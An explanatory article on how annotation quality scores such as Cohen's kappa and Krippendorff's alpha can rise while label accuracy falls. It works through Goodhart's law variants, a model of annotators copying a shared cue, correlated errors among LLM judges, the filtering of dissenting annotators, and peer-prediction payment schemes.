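# Goodhart's law in data annotation: how quality scores rise while labels get worse

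## Labels, quality scores and Goodhart's law

Data annotation is the labeling of raw material, such as texts or images, so that developers can train or test an artificial intelligence system on it. A label might record that a comment is abusive, or that one of two chatbot answers is better. An annotation pipeline is the sequence of people, models and rules that turns raw items into labels. Most pipelines are too large for anyone to check every label, so managers rely on scores to guide their decisions. The most common score is agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide decisions.

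A hypothetical company labels online comments as abusive or acceptable. In January its annotators agree on 78% of comments. They meet every month to settle the disputed ones, and by June agreement has risen to 93%. Two specialists then relabel a few hundred random comments from each month and find that the share of wrong labels has risen from 8% to 13%. In the meetings, the annotators had gradually adopted the rule that a comment without a swear word is acceptable, so they now all miss the same veiled insults. Few real projects publish both measurements, but examples of annotators agreeing on wrong labels are easy enough to find. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that 37.9% of the texts that crowdworkers had unanimously marked "consistent" were labeled "inconsistent" in both the original data and the corrected gold labels.

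### From guidelines to release

An annotation pipeline begins with guidelines, which define each label and explain how to choose between them. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend testing the guidelines in a pilot study and then working in batches. Annotators label a batch and the team evaluates it. If the result falls short, the team retrains the annotators or revises the guidelines, then repeats the process. The team often scores a batch by how much its annotators agree. Because the process repeats until the score is high enough, agreement becomes a target almost from the start.

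The manager also has to choose annotators. On crowdsourcing platforms, where strangers do small tasks for pay, the usual score is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. During the work, managers may track how much each person's labels differ from the majority's, or mix in gold items, for which they already have trusted answers.

When several people have labelled the same item, the pipeline has to reduce their labels to one. Majority vote keeps the most common label. The score at this stage is the size of the majority, and some projects discard items where it is too small. In the review stage that follows, somebody inspects a sample of finished labels and computes an error rate, which is the number of errors found divided by the number of items inspected. At release, the team publishes the dataset with a paper describing it, and the most common measure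 of quality in such papers is again agreement.

### Agreement, corrected for chance

Raw percentages flatter annotators when one label dominates. Two people who mark nearly everything "acceptable" will nearly always agree, even if neither of them reads the comments. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments. They both call 20 abusive and both call 60 acceptable. They disagree on the other 20, with each calling ten of those abusive. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each used "abusive" 30% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of comments and both choose "acceptable" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total of 0.58. Kappa is then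 (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

If Ana and Ben instead each label ten comments abusive, with no overlap, they agree on the remaining 80. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa drops to −0.11. Kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on the annotators, so a team that changes which items it collects can change the score without anybody labelling better. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, extends the same idea to any number of annotators, missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

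A rising agreement coefficient can be hard to interpret. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training annotators to find arguments with unstated parts in tweets. Alpha rose from 0.018 on the first training set to 0.454 on the third. The annotators had started writing out their reconstruction of each argument, which presumably helped, but the sharpest rise came after the project restricted its material to controversial content. A later review also found that one annotator had produced streaks of off-topic work in every phase. Alpha alone cannot show how much of the gain came from better annotators and how much from more suitable tweets.

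These coefficients measure reliability (whether the labels would come out the same if somebody repeated the work), not validity (whether the labels are right). James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) add in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators may all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

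Researchers still confuse the two properties in print. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) concludes that annotation speed and quality evolve independently, using kappa as its measure of quality. In the same data, the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and annotators gave the same label in longer and longer runs. The finding holds for agreement, but kappa cannot show whether the faster labels were also less accurate.

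### What 591 dataset papers report

Klie and colleagues collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets and recorded how each team managed quality. In 298 of them, people labelled or wrote the data. Of these 298 papers, 52% reported agreement, 18% reported an error rate and 9% used gold items, while a third mentioned no way of estimating quality. Majority vote was the most common method for settling on one label, but in 46% of the papers where this step applied, Klie and colleagues could not tell which method the team had used. They graded about 30% of the papers as subpar overall and 25% as excellent.

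These figures probably make typical practice look better than it is, because the sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences. But they cover only what the papers reported, and some teams may have done more. One researcher labelled all 591 papers, in several passes, so the survey has no agreement figure for its own labels.

The survey found that papers often misused agreement measures. In about half of the cases, they reported the value without interpreting it. Some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable", and others applied cut-offs meant for one coefficient to another. Few of the datasets reached Krippendorff's own threshold for reliable labels, an alpha of 0.8, although Klie and colleagues warn that all such thresholds lack a theoretical foundation.

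Teams mostly computed error rates from small samples, with a median of 200 items. At the survey's median error rate of 6%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues advise inspecting at least 500 items.

Klie and colleagues give TACRED, a dataset for extracting relations from text, as an example of what can go wrong. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. A later group checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were. Klie and colleagues treat this as a case for larger samples, but sample size can't explain the difference. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, and chance would almost never reduce that to the roughly 20 the creators found. Either the sample was not random or, more likely, the two groups defined errors differently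 or checked with different care.

### What a label can be wrong about

Underlying quality is how well labels match what the project wants them to record. This target can be a fact, such as who is speaking in a video; the judgement of a careful expert, as when lawyers classify court decisions; or the spread of judgements in a population, as with offensiveness or humour. When the target is expert judgement, a label is wrong if a competent expert with enough time would have chosen a different one, but experts disagree, so some labels will always be arguable.

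When readers' judgements vary, it is hard to call a single label wrong. If 30% of readers find a joke offensive, an annotator who marks it offensive is reporting accurately, and so is a colleague who marks it harmless. The recorded proportion can still be wrong, and majority vote makes it wrong by design because it keeps only "harmless" and discards the 30%. Perfect agreement among a large group of annotators would suggest that the group does not resemble the population. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a systematic review of annotation research, examines how well current aggregation methods distinguish random noise from real differences of opinion.

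People still misread and misclick on subjective tasks, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) is an attempt to separate these mistakes from genuine disagreement. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and explained each label. In a later round, they saw everyone's labels and explanations for each item and approved or rejected each one, including their own. A label counts as an error if no one who gave it approved their own explanation in that round.

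This is a sensible test for slips, but it will miss a misunderstanding that the annotator still holds. It may also count a defensible minority reading as an error if the annotator abandoned it after seeing three opposing explanations. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation trouble (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator). Each calls for a different remedy, but an agreement coefficient combines them all into one number.

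### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation targeted whichever measure of the money supply had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had chosen. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any regularity in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observations to support it.

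*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar law, arguably an earlier one. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers, which an outside evaluator uncovered.

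The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities. She was discussing examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a short reference entry on the term. Klie and colleagues warn in passing that annotators can game bonus targets, and in a footnote they credit Strathern's sentence to Goodhart, a common misattribution.

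Campbell's wording is useful for annotation because it covers damage to the process being measured, while Goodhart and Strathern describe only a measure that stops working. The invented company's process was damaged in this way when the pursuit of agreement changed the working rules and therefore the labels.

### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people usually group together as Goodhart's law. They write G for the goal and M for the proxy, the measurable score that people use in place of the goal.

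| Variant | What breaks the link between score and goal | Labelling example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect score also selects for its noise | The annotator with the highest agreement after 20 items is partly just lucky |
| Extremal | Very high scores lie outside the range where people saw the link hold | Agreement of 0.7 went with clear guidelines, but 0.99 goes with annotators copying each other |
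| Causal | The manager's own intervention moves the score without moving the goal | Careful annotators take longer, so a manager sets a minimum time per item and hasty annotators wait it out |
| Adversarial | People with other aims act on the score | Workers who earn a bonus for matching their peers settle on one answer in a group chat |

Regressional failure has the simplest mathematics, M = G + noise, where M is the score and G is the goal. If skill and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an annotator who scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points better. Choosing the top scorers still helps, but less than the scores suggest. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise produces only this weak effect. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that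 huge errors are more common than huge merits, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and picking the highest scorer is worse than picking a merely good one.

Causal failure can happen without any noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the automatic scoring of chatbot answers. If informative answers also tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The invented company's trouble was mostly of this kind. Clear guidelines raise both agreement and accuracy, but a crude rule about swear words raises only agreement.

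*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussions. But anyone who ranks annotators by a noisy score will still encounter the regressional effect, and better incentives will not remove it.

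### Scores from inside and outside the process

Until the specialists arrived, the comment-labelling company had computed its measure of quality from its own labels. A self-produced score like this is a proxy that people compute from the output of the process they are optimising. Other examples are agreement, the size of the majority and an annotator's distance from the majority. The specialists calculated their error rate by drawing comments at random and judging them independently, and the team had no influence over their answers.

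A change in the annotation process can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Suppose the company tells its annotators to mark a comment as abusive exactly when it contains a word from a fixed list. If they comply, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, whatever words are on the list, but the specialists' error rate falls only if the list is a good one.

Teams still rely on self-produced scores, understandably, because measuring agreement requires only one extra label per item. An outside check requires some truth to compare with, and Harvey and colleagues observe that a team with the truth for every item would not need annotation. Many checks fall between these two kinds. For example, the TACRED team inspected 300 of its own labels, which went beyond counting matches between annotators but still relied on the team's own idea of an error.

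A score can become less informative even when the systems being scored had no part in producing the annotations behind it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied ten systems from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. Developers compete on leaderboard scores that compare those sentences with ones chosen by human annotators. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the systems' explanations and found that the ratings correlated poorly with the leaderboard scores. They also found that the scores became less informative the more often developers used them.

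## How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Agreement rose at the comment-labelling company because its annotators had adopted the same shortcut. Any cue that annotators follow instead of reading the item can raise agreement this way, whether it is a keyword, a colleague's answer or a suggestion on the screen. A small model shows how far agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

### A model of copying

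The correct answer is yes for half the items and no for the other half. An annotator who reads an item answers correctly with probability a = 0.80. Each item also has a cue, visible to all annotators, that is correct with probability s = 0.70. On each item, each annotator copies the cue with probability c and otherwise reads the item. Readers' errors are independent of each other and of the cue's errors. Readers and the cue are each as likely to be wrong on yes items as on no items.

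The accuracy of a single label is a weighted average of reading and copying:

accuracy = (1 − c)a + cs

Because the cue is worse than reading, more copying always lowers this figure.

Agreement takes more work, because two annotators can match in three ways. With probability c² they both copy, and then they always match. With probability 2c(1 − c) one copies while the other reads, and they match if cue and reader are both right or both wrong, which happens 62% of the time. With probability (1 − c)² they both read, and they match 68% of the time. Adding these up gives

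agreement = c² + 2c(1 − c)[as + (1 − a)(1 − s)] + (1 − c)²[a² + (1 − a)²]

Everyone answers "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1.

At c = 0.5, each annotator is right with probability 0.9 when the cue is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. A majority vote of five annotators is therefore right on 99.1% of items with a right cue and 31.7% of items with a wrong cue. Since the cue is right on 70% of items, the majority vote's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 99.1% + 0.3 × 31.7%, or 79%.

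| Copying (c) | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of five-person majority | Cue's match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 80% | 94% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 75% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 71% | 70% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Single labels lose ten percentage points of accuracy from top to bottom, but the majority label loses 24. A majority vote among five readers corrects individual mistakes when the readers judge independently, and copying removes that independence.

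The last column matters if the cue is the answer of an AI model that the company is testing. The company measures the model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the majority label. As copying spreads, measured accuracy rises from 68% to 100%, although the model's true accuracy stays at 70%.

Agreement falls slightly before it rises. With these values the formula simplifies to 0.68 − 0.12c + 0.44c², which dips to 0.672 when annotators copy about 14% of the time and recovers to 0.68 at about 27%. While copying is rare, a copier is usually compared with a reader, and these pairs agree less often than two readers do. A manager who watched agreement closely might notice the slight fall, but would then see agreement recover as copying became more common.

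Jury theorists have used this kind of model for decades to study voters who follow an "opinion leader". Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, traces it to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989, in which the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Others later dropped that restriction. Karge shows that the covariance between two voters' correctness is c²s(1 − s), however accurate the voters are themselves. If p is the accuracy of a single label, agreement can therefore also take this form:

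agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2c²s(1 − s)

The terms in p give the agreement that two independent annotators of that accuracy would reach. As c goes from 0 to 1, these terms fall from 0.68 to 0.58, while the remaining term, which comes entirely from copying, rises from 0 to 0.42. Total agreement therefore rises from 0.68 to 1.

Hiring more annotators does not necessarily help. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. In the copying model, this happens only when c is below 1 − 1/(2a), which is 0.375 here. Above that level, most annotators are wrong whenever the cue is wrong, so the majority of a larger group matches the cue more often. At c = 0.5, a single annotator is right about 75% of the time, a majority of five 79%, and a majority of 101 only 71%.

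### Shared error in a real panel

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared error among nine AI models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94% of pairs, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right on 72.0%, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

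Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. The result stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 when Kohli changed the prompt, dataset or task. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In the copying model at c = 0.5, the correlation is 0.28 and five annotators are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

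When the models in one of Kohli's variations reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose to 0.456 and the accuracy of their majority vote fell to 69.2%. However, the study's "correct" answers are the majority vote of 100 people, and many items divide people. Some of the models' errors may be defensible minority readings, and a mistake that most of the 100 people made would not count as an error.

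### When ordinary noise is enough

Copying leads annotators to make the same mistakes. A score can also mislead when its errors are random, and how much harm this does depends on how those errors are distributed.

Suppose a manager scores many batches of labels and keeps the best ones. This is the regressional case from Manheim and Garrabrant's list, M = G + ξ, with ξ for the error and each quantity measured from its average. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then

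expected quality = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) × M

The fraction of a batch's above-average score that reflects real quality is always positive, so stricter selection keeps improving quality. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of five points. The top 10% of batches then score 12.4 points above average but are 6.2 points better, while the top 1% score 18.8 points above average but are 9.4 points better. The stricter choice disappoints the manager more because the gap between score and quality is larger, but it still yields better batches.

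*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how agents can reason about a world they are part of, considers regressional failure the easiest of the four kinds to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how. A manager who knows the two variances can shrink each score by the fraction above. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse what happens among the highest-scoring options for other kinds of error. They assume that the error is independent of quality and that both have finite variance. They then compute the correlation between score and quality within the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If the correlation goes to zero, raising the score further becomes useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it turns negative, raising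 the score further does harm, which they call the strong form. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

With normal errors, the correlation falls to zero extremely slowly. Exponential errors give a cleaner example of the weak form. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors average 0.1. As the manager raises the threshold to 1, the average quality of the batches that pass rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 for any higher threshold. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that the expected excess over any level is the same, so the mix of good and bad batches that pass stops changing.

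Power-law errors produce the strong form. Suppose quality is as before, but the smallest error is 0.1 and the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5. Average quality is then 0.88 for batches that score above 1.1, 0.64 for those above 2, and 0.52 for those above 11, barely better than the 0.50 of unselected batches. A batch needs a very large error to score above 11, and good batches are hardly more likely than bad ones to have an error that is large enough.

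"Harm" here means harm compared with a gentler selection. If the error is independent of quality, choosing the batches above a threshold is never worse on average than choosing at random, because a better batch is always at least as likely to pass. The strong form may also appear only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where quality also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error, it appears only when the manager keeps about one option in four million. If quality has the thicker tail, the correlation approaches 1 and the score works very well at the top of its range.

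Thick tails don't explain much about agreement. Agreement and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them cannot have a power-law tail. Thick tails are a more serious concern for scores with no upper limit, such as click counts.

### When the error depends on quality

In the copying model, agreement overstates label quality most where copying has lowered it most. Suppose the company has ten teams that differ only in how much they copy, from not at all to always. If it picks the team with the highest agreement, it gets the one that always copies, whose majority label is right 70% of the time. A team picked at random would be more accurate on average, which could not happen if errors were independent.

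Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If quality and error are normally distributed but correlated, the expected quality of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

(Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov) × m

where Cov is the covariance between quality and error. Setting it to zero gives back the fraction from the independent case. If Cov is negative enough, the numerator is negative too, and a higher score means lower quality. For example, with Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and Cov = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so options that score four points above average are on average one point worse. No thick tail is necessary. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that quality varies more than the error does, and under that assumption selection still improves quality.

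A manager could detect this kind of reversal early. With normal distributions, the relationship between score and quality has the same direction at every score, so a pilot study with trusted labels would show that high scores go with low quality. A pilot can miss a reversal caused by copying, because the relationship can change afterwards. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy while teams differ mainly in how well they read, but once a cue appears and they differ mainly in how much they copy, higher agreement goes with lower accuracy.

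The worst case is also much worse when the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so the usual checks would find nothing wrong, but its tail is thicker where quality is lower. As selection tightens, expected quality falls without limit. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors also go with low quality, and selection drives expected quality down to its lowest possible value. Expected quality reaches that value faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

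The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it for cases where quality falls to its minimum, so the power-law example with independent errors would count as weak. They call the normal case "benign" because the correlation disappears while quality keeps rising. Both worst cases are mathematical constructions that show what is possible, and neither paper estimates how often real scores behave this way.

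### Three readings of a rising score

Suppose the company's agreement has risen from 0.68 to 0.93 and nobody has checked the labels against anything else. Under the copying model, that rise can happen in at least three ways.

| What happened | Settings | Agreement | Unanimous items (five annotators) | Majority accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rose because training made annotators better readers | a = 0.963, no copying | 0.93 | 83% | 94% to over 99.9% |
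| Quality stood still because annotators copied a good cue | a = 0.80, s = 0.94, c = 0.84 | 0.93 | 83% | 94% to 94% |
| Quality fell because annotators copied a poor cue | a = 0.80, s = 0.70, c = 0.90 | 0.93 | 83% | 94% to 70% |

Kappa is 0.86 in every row, and the share of unanimous items is the same to the nearest percentage point. With the good cue, whether quality stayed the same depends on what the company publishes. The accuracy of single labels rose from 80% to 92%, so a project that collects only one label per item would have ended up with much more accurate labels.

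More annotators or a better coefficient would not solve the problem, because comparisons between annotators cancel out whatever they have in common. A statistical model by Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, makes this easy to see. It treats a label as a sum:

label = truth + item error + annotator error + momentary error

Item error comes from the item and affects everyone who reads it. Annotator error is a person's stable tendency, such as being too strict. Momentary error covers tiredness and slips. For categorical labels, such as yes/no, the sum determines the probability of a correct answer rather than the label itself, but the logic is simplest with ratings.

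Suppose a veiled insult deserves a 6 on a ten-point scale of abuse, but its polite wording lowers everyone's rating by two points. Ana tends to rate half a point high and Ben half a point low, so they give it 4.5 and 3.5, a difference of 1. The true score and the two-point error don't affect that difference, because both are part of each rating and cancel out in the subtraction. If Ana and Ben then talk it over and settle on 4, they agree, but the rating is still two points too low.

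Averaging over more people also fails to remove shared errors. It reduces momentary error, as well as annotator error if people's individual tendencies balance out. But if the whole team has learned from the same overly strict guidelines, their common tendency stays in the average, along with the item error. When annotators copy each other, individual errors that averaging would have removed become shared errors that stay in the average.

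The model also has a version for subjective tasks, in which the true label may differ from one annotator to another. Chew and colleagues fitted both versions to the VariErr data, whose four annotators had later judged their own labels. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling rounds. Error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05) when they counted only labels that the annotator had later rejected.

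The two versions identify different problems, and we can't tell from the data which notion of truth is right. Both also miss any mistake that all four annotators made and still believed, because the consensus and the self-reviews come from the same people. Chew and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that annotators who consistently agree may share a real interpretation or just a rule of thumb or the same training examples.

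Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary in SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that the experts' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 in their first round to 0.71 in their second, when they could see each other's earlier scores. This rise is hard to interpret because the experts may have noticed their own mistakes or given in to their colleagues. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, so anyone choosing a panel by agreement would have preferred the crowd after the experts' first round and the experts after their second.

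The choice would have mattered a great deal, because although each panel was consistent within itself, the correlation between the two panels' average ratings was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on which aspect of the summaries they were rating. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarized but showed no detectable difference between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, which is a serious defect if the goal is to rank them. The experts' ratings did separate the systems, but Narayanan points out that this does not prove the experts were right.

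## Paying and selecting annotators for agreement

Managers can raise agreement by writing narrower guidelines, settling disputed items in favour of the majority, removing annotators who often disagree, or paying people for giving the same answer as their colleagues. Each of these can make labels more accurate if people disagreed because they were careless or confused. But if some disagreed because they had noticed something the others missed, the labels get worse even though agreement rises.

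Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, nine of whom had managed projects. Most of the managers tried to reach high agreement, although several interviewees acknowledged that it doesn't imply correct labels. They often felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data. The group is too small and too academic to show how common this is in companies, but the interviews suggest that better statistical training alone would not change much.

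### Rewriting the task

Suppose the guidelines for labelling abusive comments do not cover comments that quote a slur to criticise it. Half the annotators mark such comments as abusive and half do not, each quite consistently. Adding one sentence to the guidelines removes the disagreement, and the labels then follow one definition of abuse instead of two. This improves the labels, provided the new definition matches what the project is meant to measure.

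Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for this kind of problem, where the instructions omit information the annotator needs, and "impossibility" for cases where the item itself omits it. If an annotator sees the comment "Great parking, as always" without the post it replies to, no guideline can help them determine whether it is friendly. A rule to choose "acceptable" when in doubt would produce perfect agreement on such comments without adding any information about them. Showing annotators the whole conversation or setting the comment aside as undecidable would help.

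A team can also raise agreement by changing how much text gets one label. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualise a woman. Lawyers and witnesses interrupted each other so often that annotators could not tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer stretches of text to increase agreement. A lawyer who raised a woman's sex life three times in one exchange then counted the same as a lawyer who raised it once. The interviewee knew that repetition affects listeners and described the decision as a question of priorities. The longer unit may be fine for studying which stereotypes occur in a trial, but it discards much of the evidence of how heavily lawyers rely on them.

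### Settling disputes

Adjudication combines an item's conflicting labels into one by vote, discussion or a senior annotator's decision. Voting works very well when annotators make independent mistakes. With copying set to zero in the copying model, voting raised accuracy from 80% for one annotator to 94% for five.

A discussion has larger effects than a vote because it also changes how people label afterwards. Suppose four annotators mark "Great parking, as always" acceptable, and the fifth points out that the comment replies to a report of a fatal crash. If the group considers her reason, it will correct the label, and all five will check the context next time. If they just vote, the label will stay wrong and she will learn not to raise objections. A manager can get some idea of which is happening by recording how often meetings overturn the majority. If none does in a year, the group is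 probably just voting.

*The Consensus Trap* argues that annotators should discuss their reasons with each other, and cites work from conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71%. According to the review, only deliberation among local experts could resolve disagreement on that scale, because they knew context that the labels left out. Their local knowledge was presumably as important as the discussion, since people who all lacked that context would also reach agreement if they met.

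Some of the pressure for a single label comes from outside the annotation team. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were ambiguous, but they needed one label for each because of what they planned to do with the data next.

### Removing annotators who disagree

To filter annotators, a manager calculates how often each person's labels match the others' and drops the people with the lowest rates. Two panels of ten annotators illustrate the possible effect, using the same numbers as the copying model, where a reader is right 80% of the time, a visible cue is right 70% of the time, and half the items are abusive.

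| Panel | Annotators removed | Agreement, before and after | Accuracy of one label, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readers and two people who click at random | The two random clickers | 61% to 68% | 74% to 80% |
| Eight people who follow the cue and two readers | The two readers | 86% to 100% | 72% to 70% |

The filter works as the manager hopes in the panel with random clickers, but in the other panel it removes the only two people who read the comments. The manager can't spot this mistake from their match rates, because each of them agrees with the rest of the panel 63% of the time, and an honest reader in the panel with random clickers does so only 64% of the time.

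Asking annotators to relabel some of their own items a few weeks later would help distinguish random clickers from careful dissenters. Someone who clicks at random will contradict about half of their earlier yes-or-no labels, whereas a careful dissenter will mostly repeat them. Researchers rarely measure this consistency, which they call test-retest reliability. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found it in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. One of their interviewees doubted that anyone had ever measured it. The test can justify removing someone for carelessness, but it can't show that the remaining annotators are right, because someone who follows a keyword rule will also be perfectly consistent.

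On subjective tasks, the filter can remove a whole point of view. According to *The Consensus Trap*, people flag hate speech considerably more often when it targets their own racial group. If two of ten annotators belong to the targeted group, they will look like outliers on the comments they understand best. The review also cites an experiment in which choosing a different jury changed 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic. It argues that high agreement scores require a team to eliminate divergent annotators or labels. This is accurate for filtering annotators by agreement, but too strong as a general claim, because better instructions can also raise agreement.

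Harvey and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and others in which managers treated nearly all low agreement as annotator error. The managers rejected the work of large numbers of people and refused to pay them. When so many people fail at once, unclear instructions or undecidable items are a likelier cause than annotator error, and a new group of annotators would have the same trouble. The remaining workers also learn from rejections what to avoid. In the research that *The Consensus Trap* reviews, workers in poorer countries who feared losing their pay suppressed their own judgement and tried to guess what the client wanted.

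### Paying for matching answers

Peer prediction schemes pay annotators based on how their reports compare with one another's. They appeal to managers who have no trusted answers to check labels against. The simplest version, output agreement, pays an annotator whenever her label matches the one another randomly chosen annotator gave the same item.

Output agreement discourages carelessness as long as most annotators are careful. Suppose a match pays $1 and everyone else reads the items and labels 80% of them correctly. An annotator who also reads them will match a colleague 68% of the time, while one who clicks at random will match only 50% of the time. Reading therefore earns 18 cents more per item on average, which makes it worthwhile for anyone who values the effort at less than that.

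When pay depends on agreement, annotators earn less for honest but unusual judgements. Suppose Ana earns $1 if her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She recognises a veiled insult but expects only 30% of her colleagues to do the same. The label "abusive" would earn her 30 cents on average and "acceptable" 70 cents, so she earns more by choosing the label she believes is wrong.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one scheme that reduces this problem by dividing the payment for a match by how common the label is. If 10% of all labels are "abusive", Ana can expect $0.30 / 0.10 = $3 for her honest answer and $0.70 / 0.90 = $0.78 for the other. Her honest answer pays more because 30%, though a minority, is three times the label's usual rate. A manager can scale down all the payments to fit the budget.

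Another scheme subtracts the matches expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The result is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. If everybody marks everything "acceptable", they earn nothing, because they match 100% of the time and would be expected to do so by chance. Other schemes also ask annotators to predict their colleagues' answers and pay for good predictions.

Under suitable assumptions, all these schemes make honest reading an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone. But they also have other equilibria. If nobody else reads the items, an annotator gains nothing by reading them, because participants can only be "rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy", as Gao and colleagues put it. Designers responded by looking for schemes in which honest reading was the best-paid equilibrium.

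### Why peer prediction can reward a shortcut

Gao and colleagues show that this hope depends on the unrealistic assumption that each annotator learns only one thing about an item. Their argument has three premises.

1. An annotator can learn something informative about an item, but only with effort. In their main example, students grade each other's essays and have to read them properly to judge their quality.
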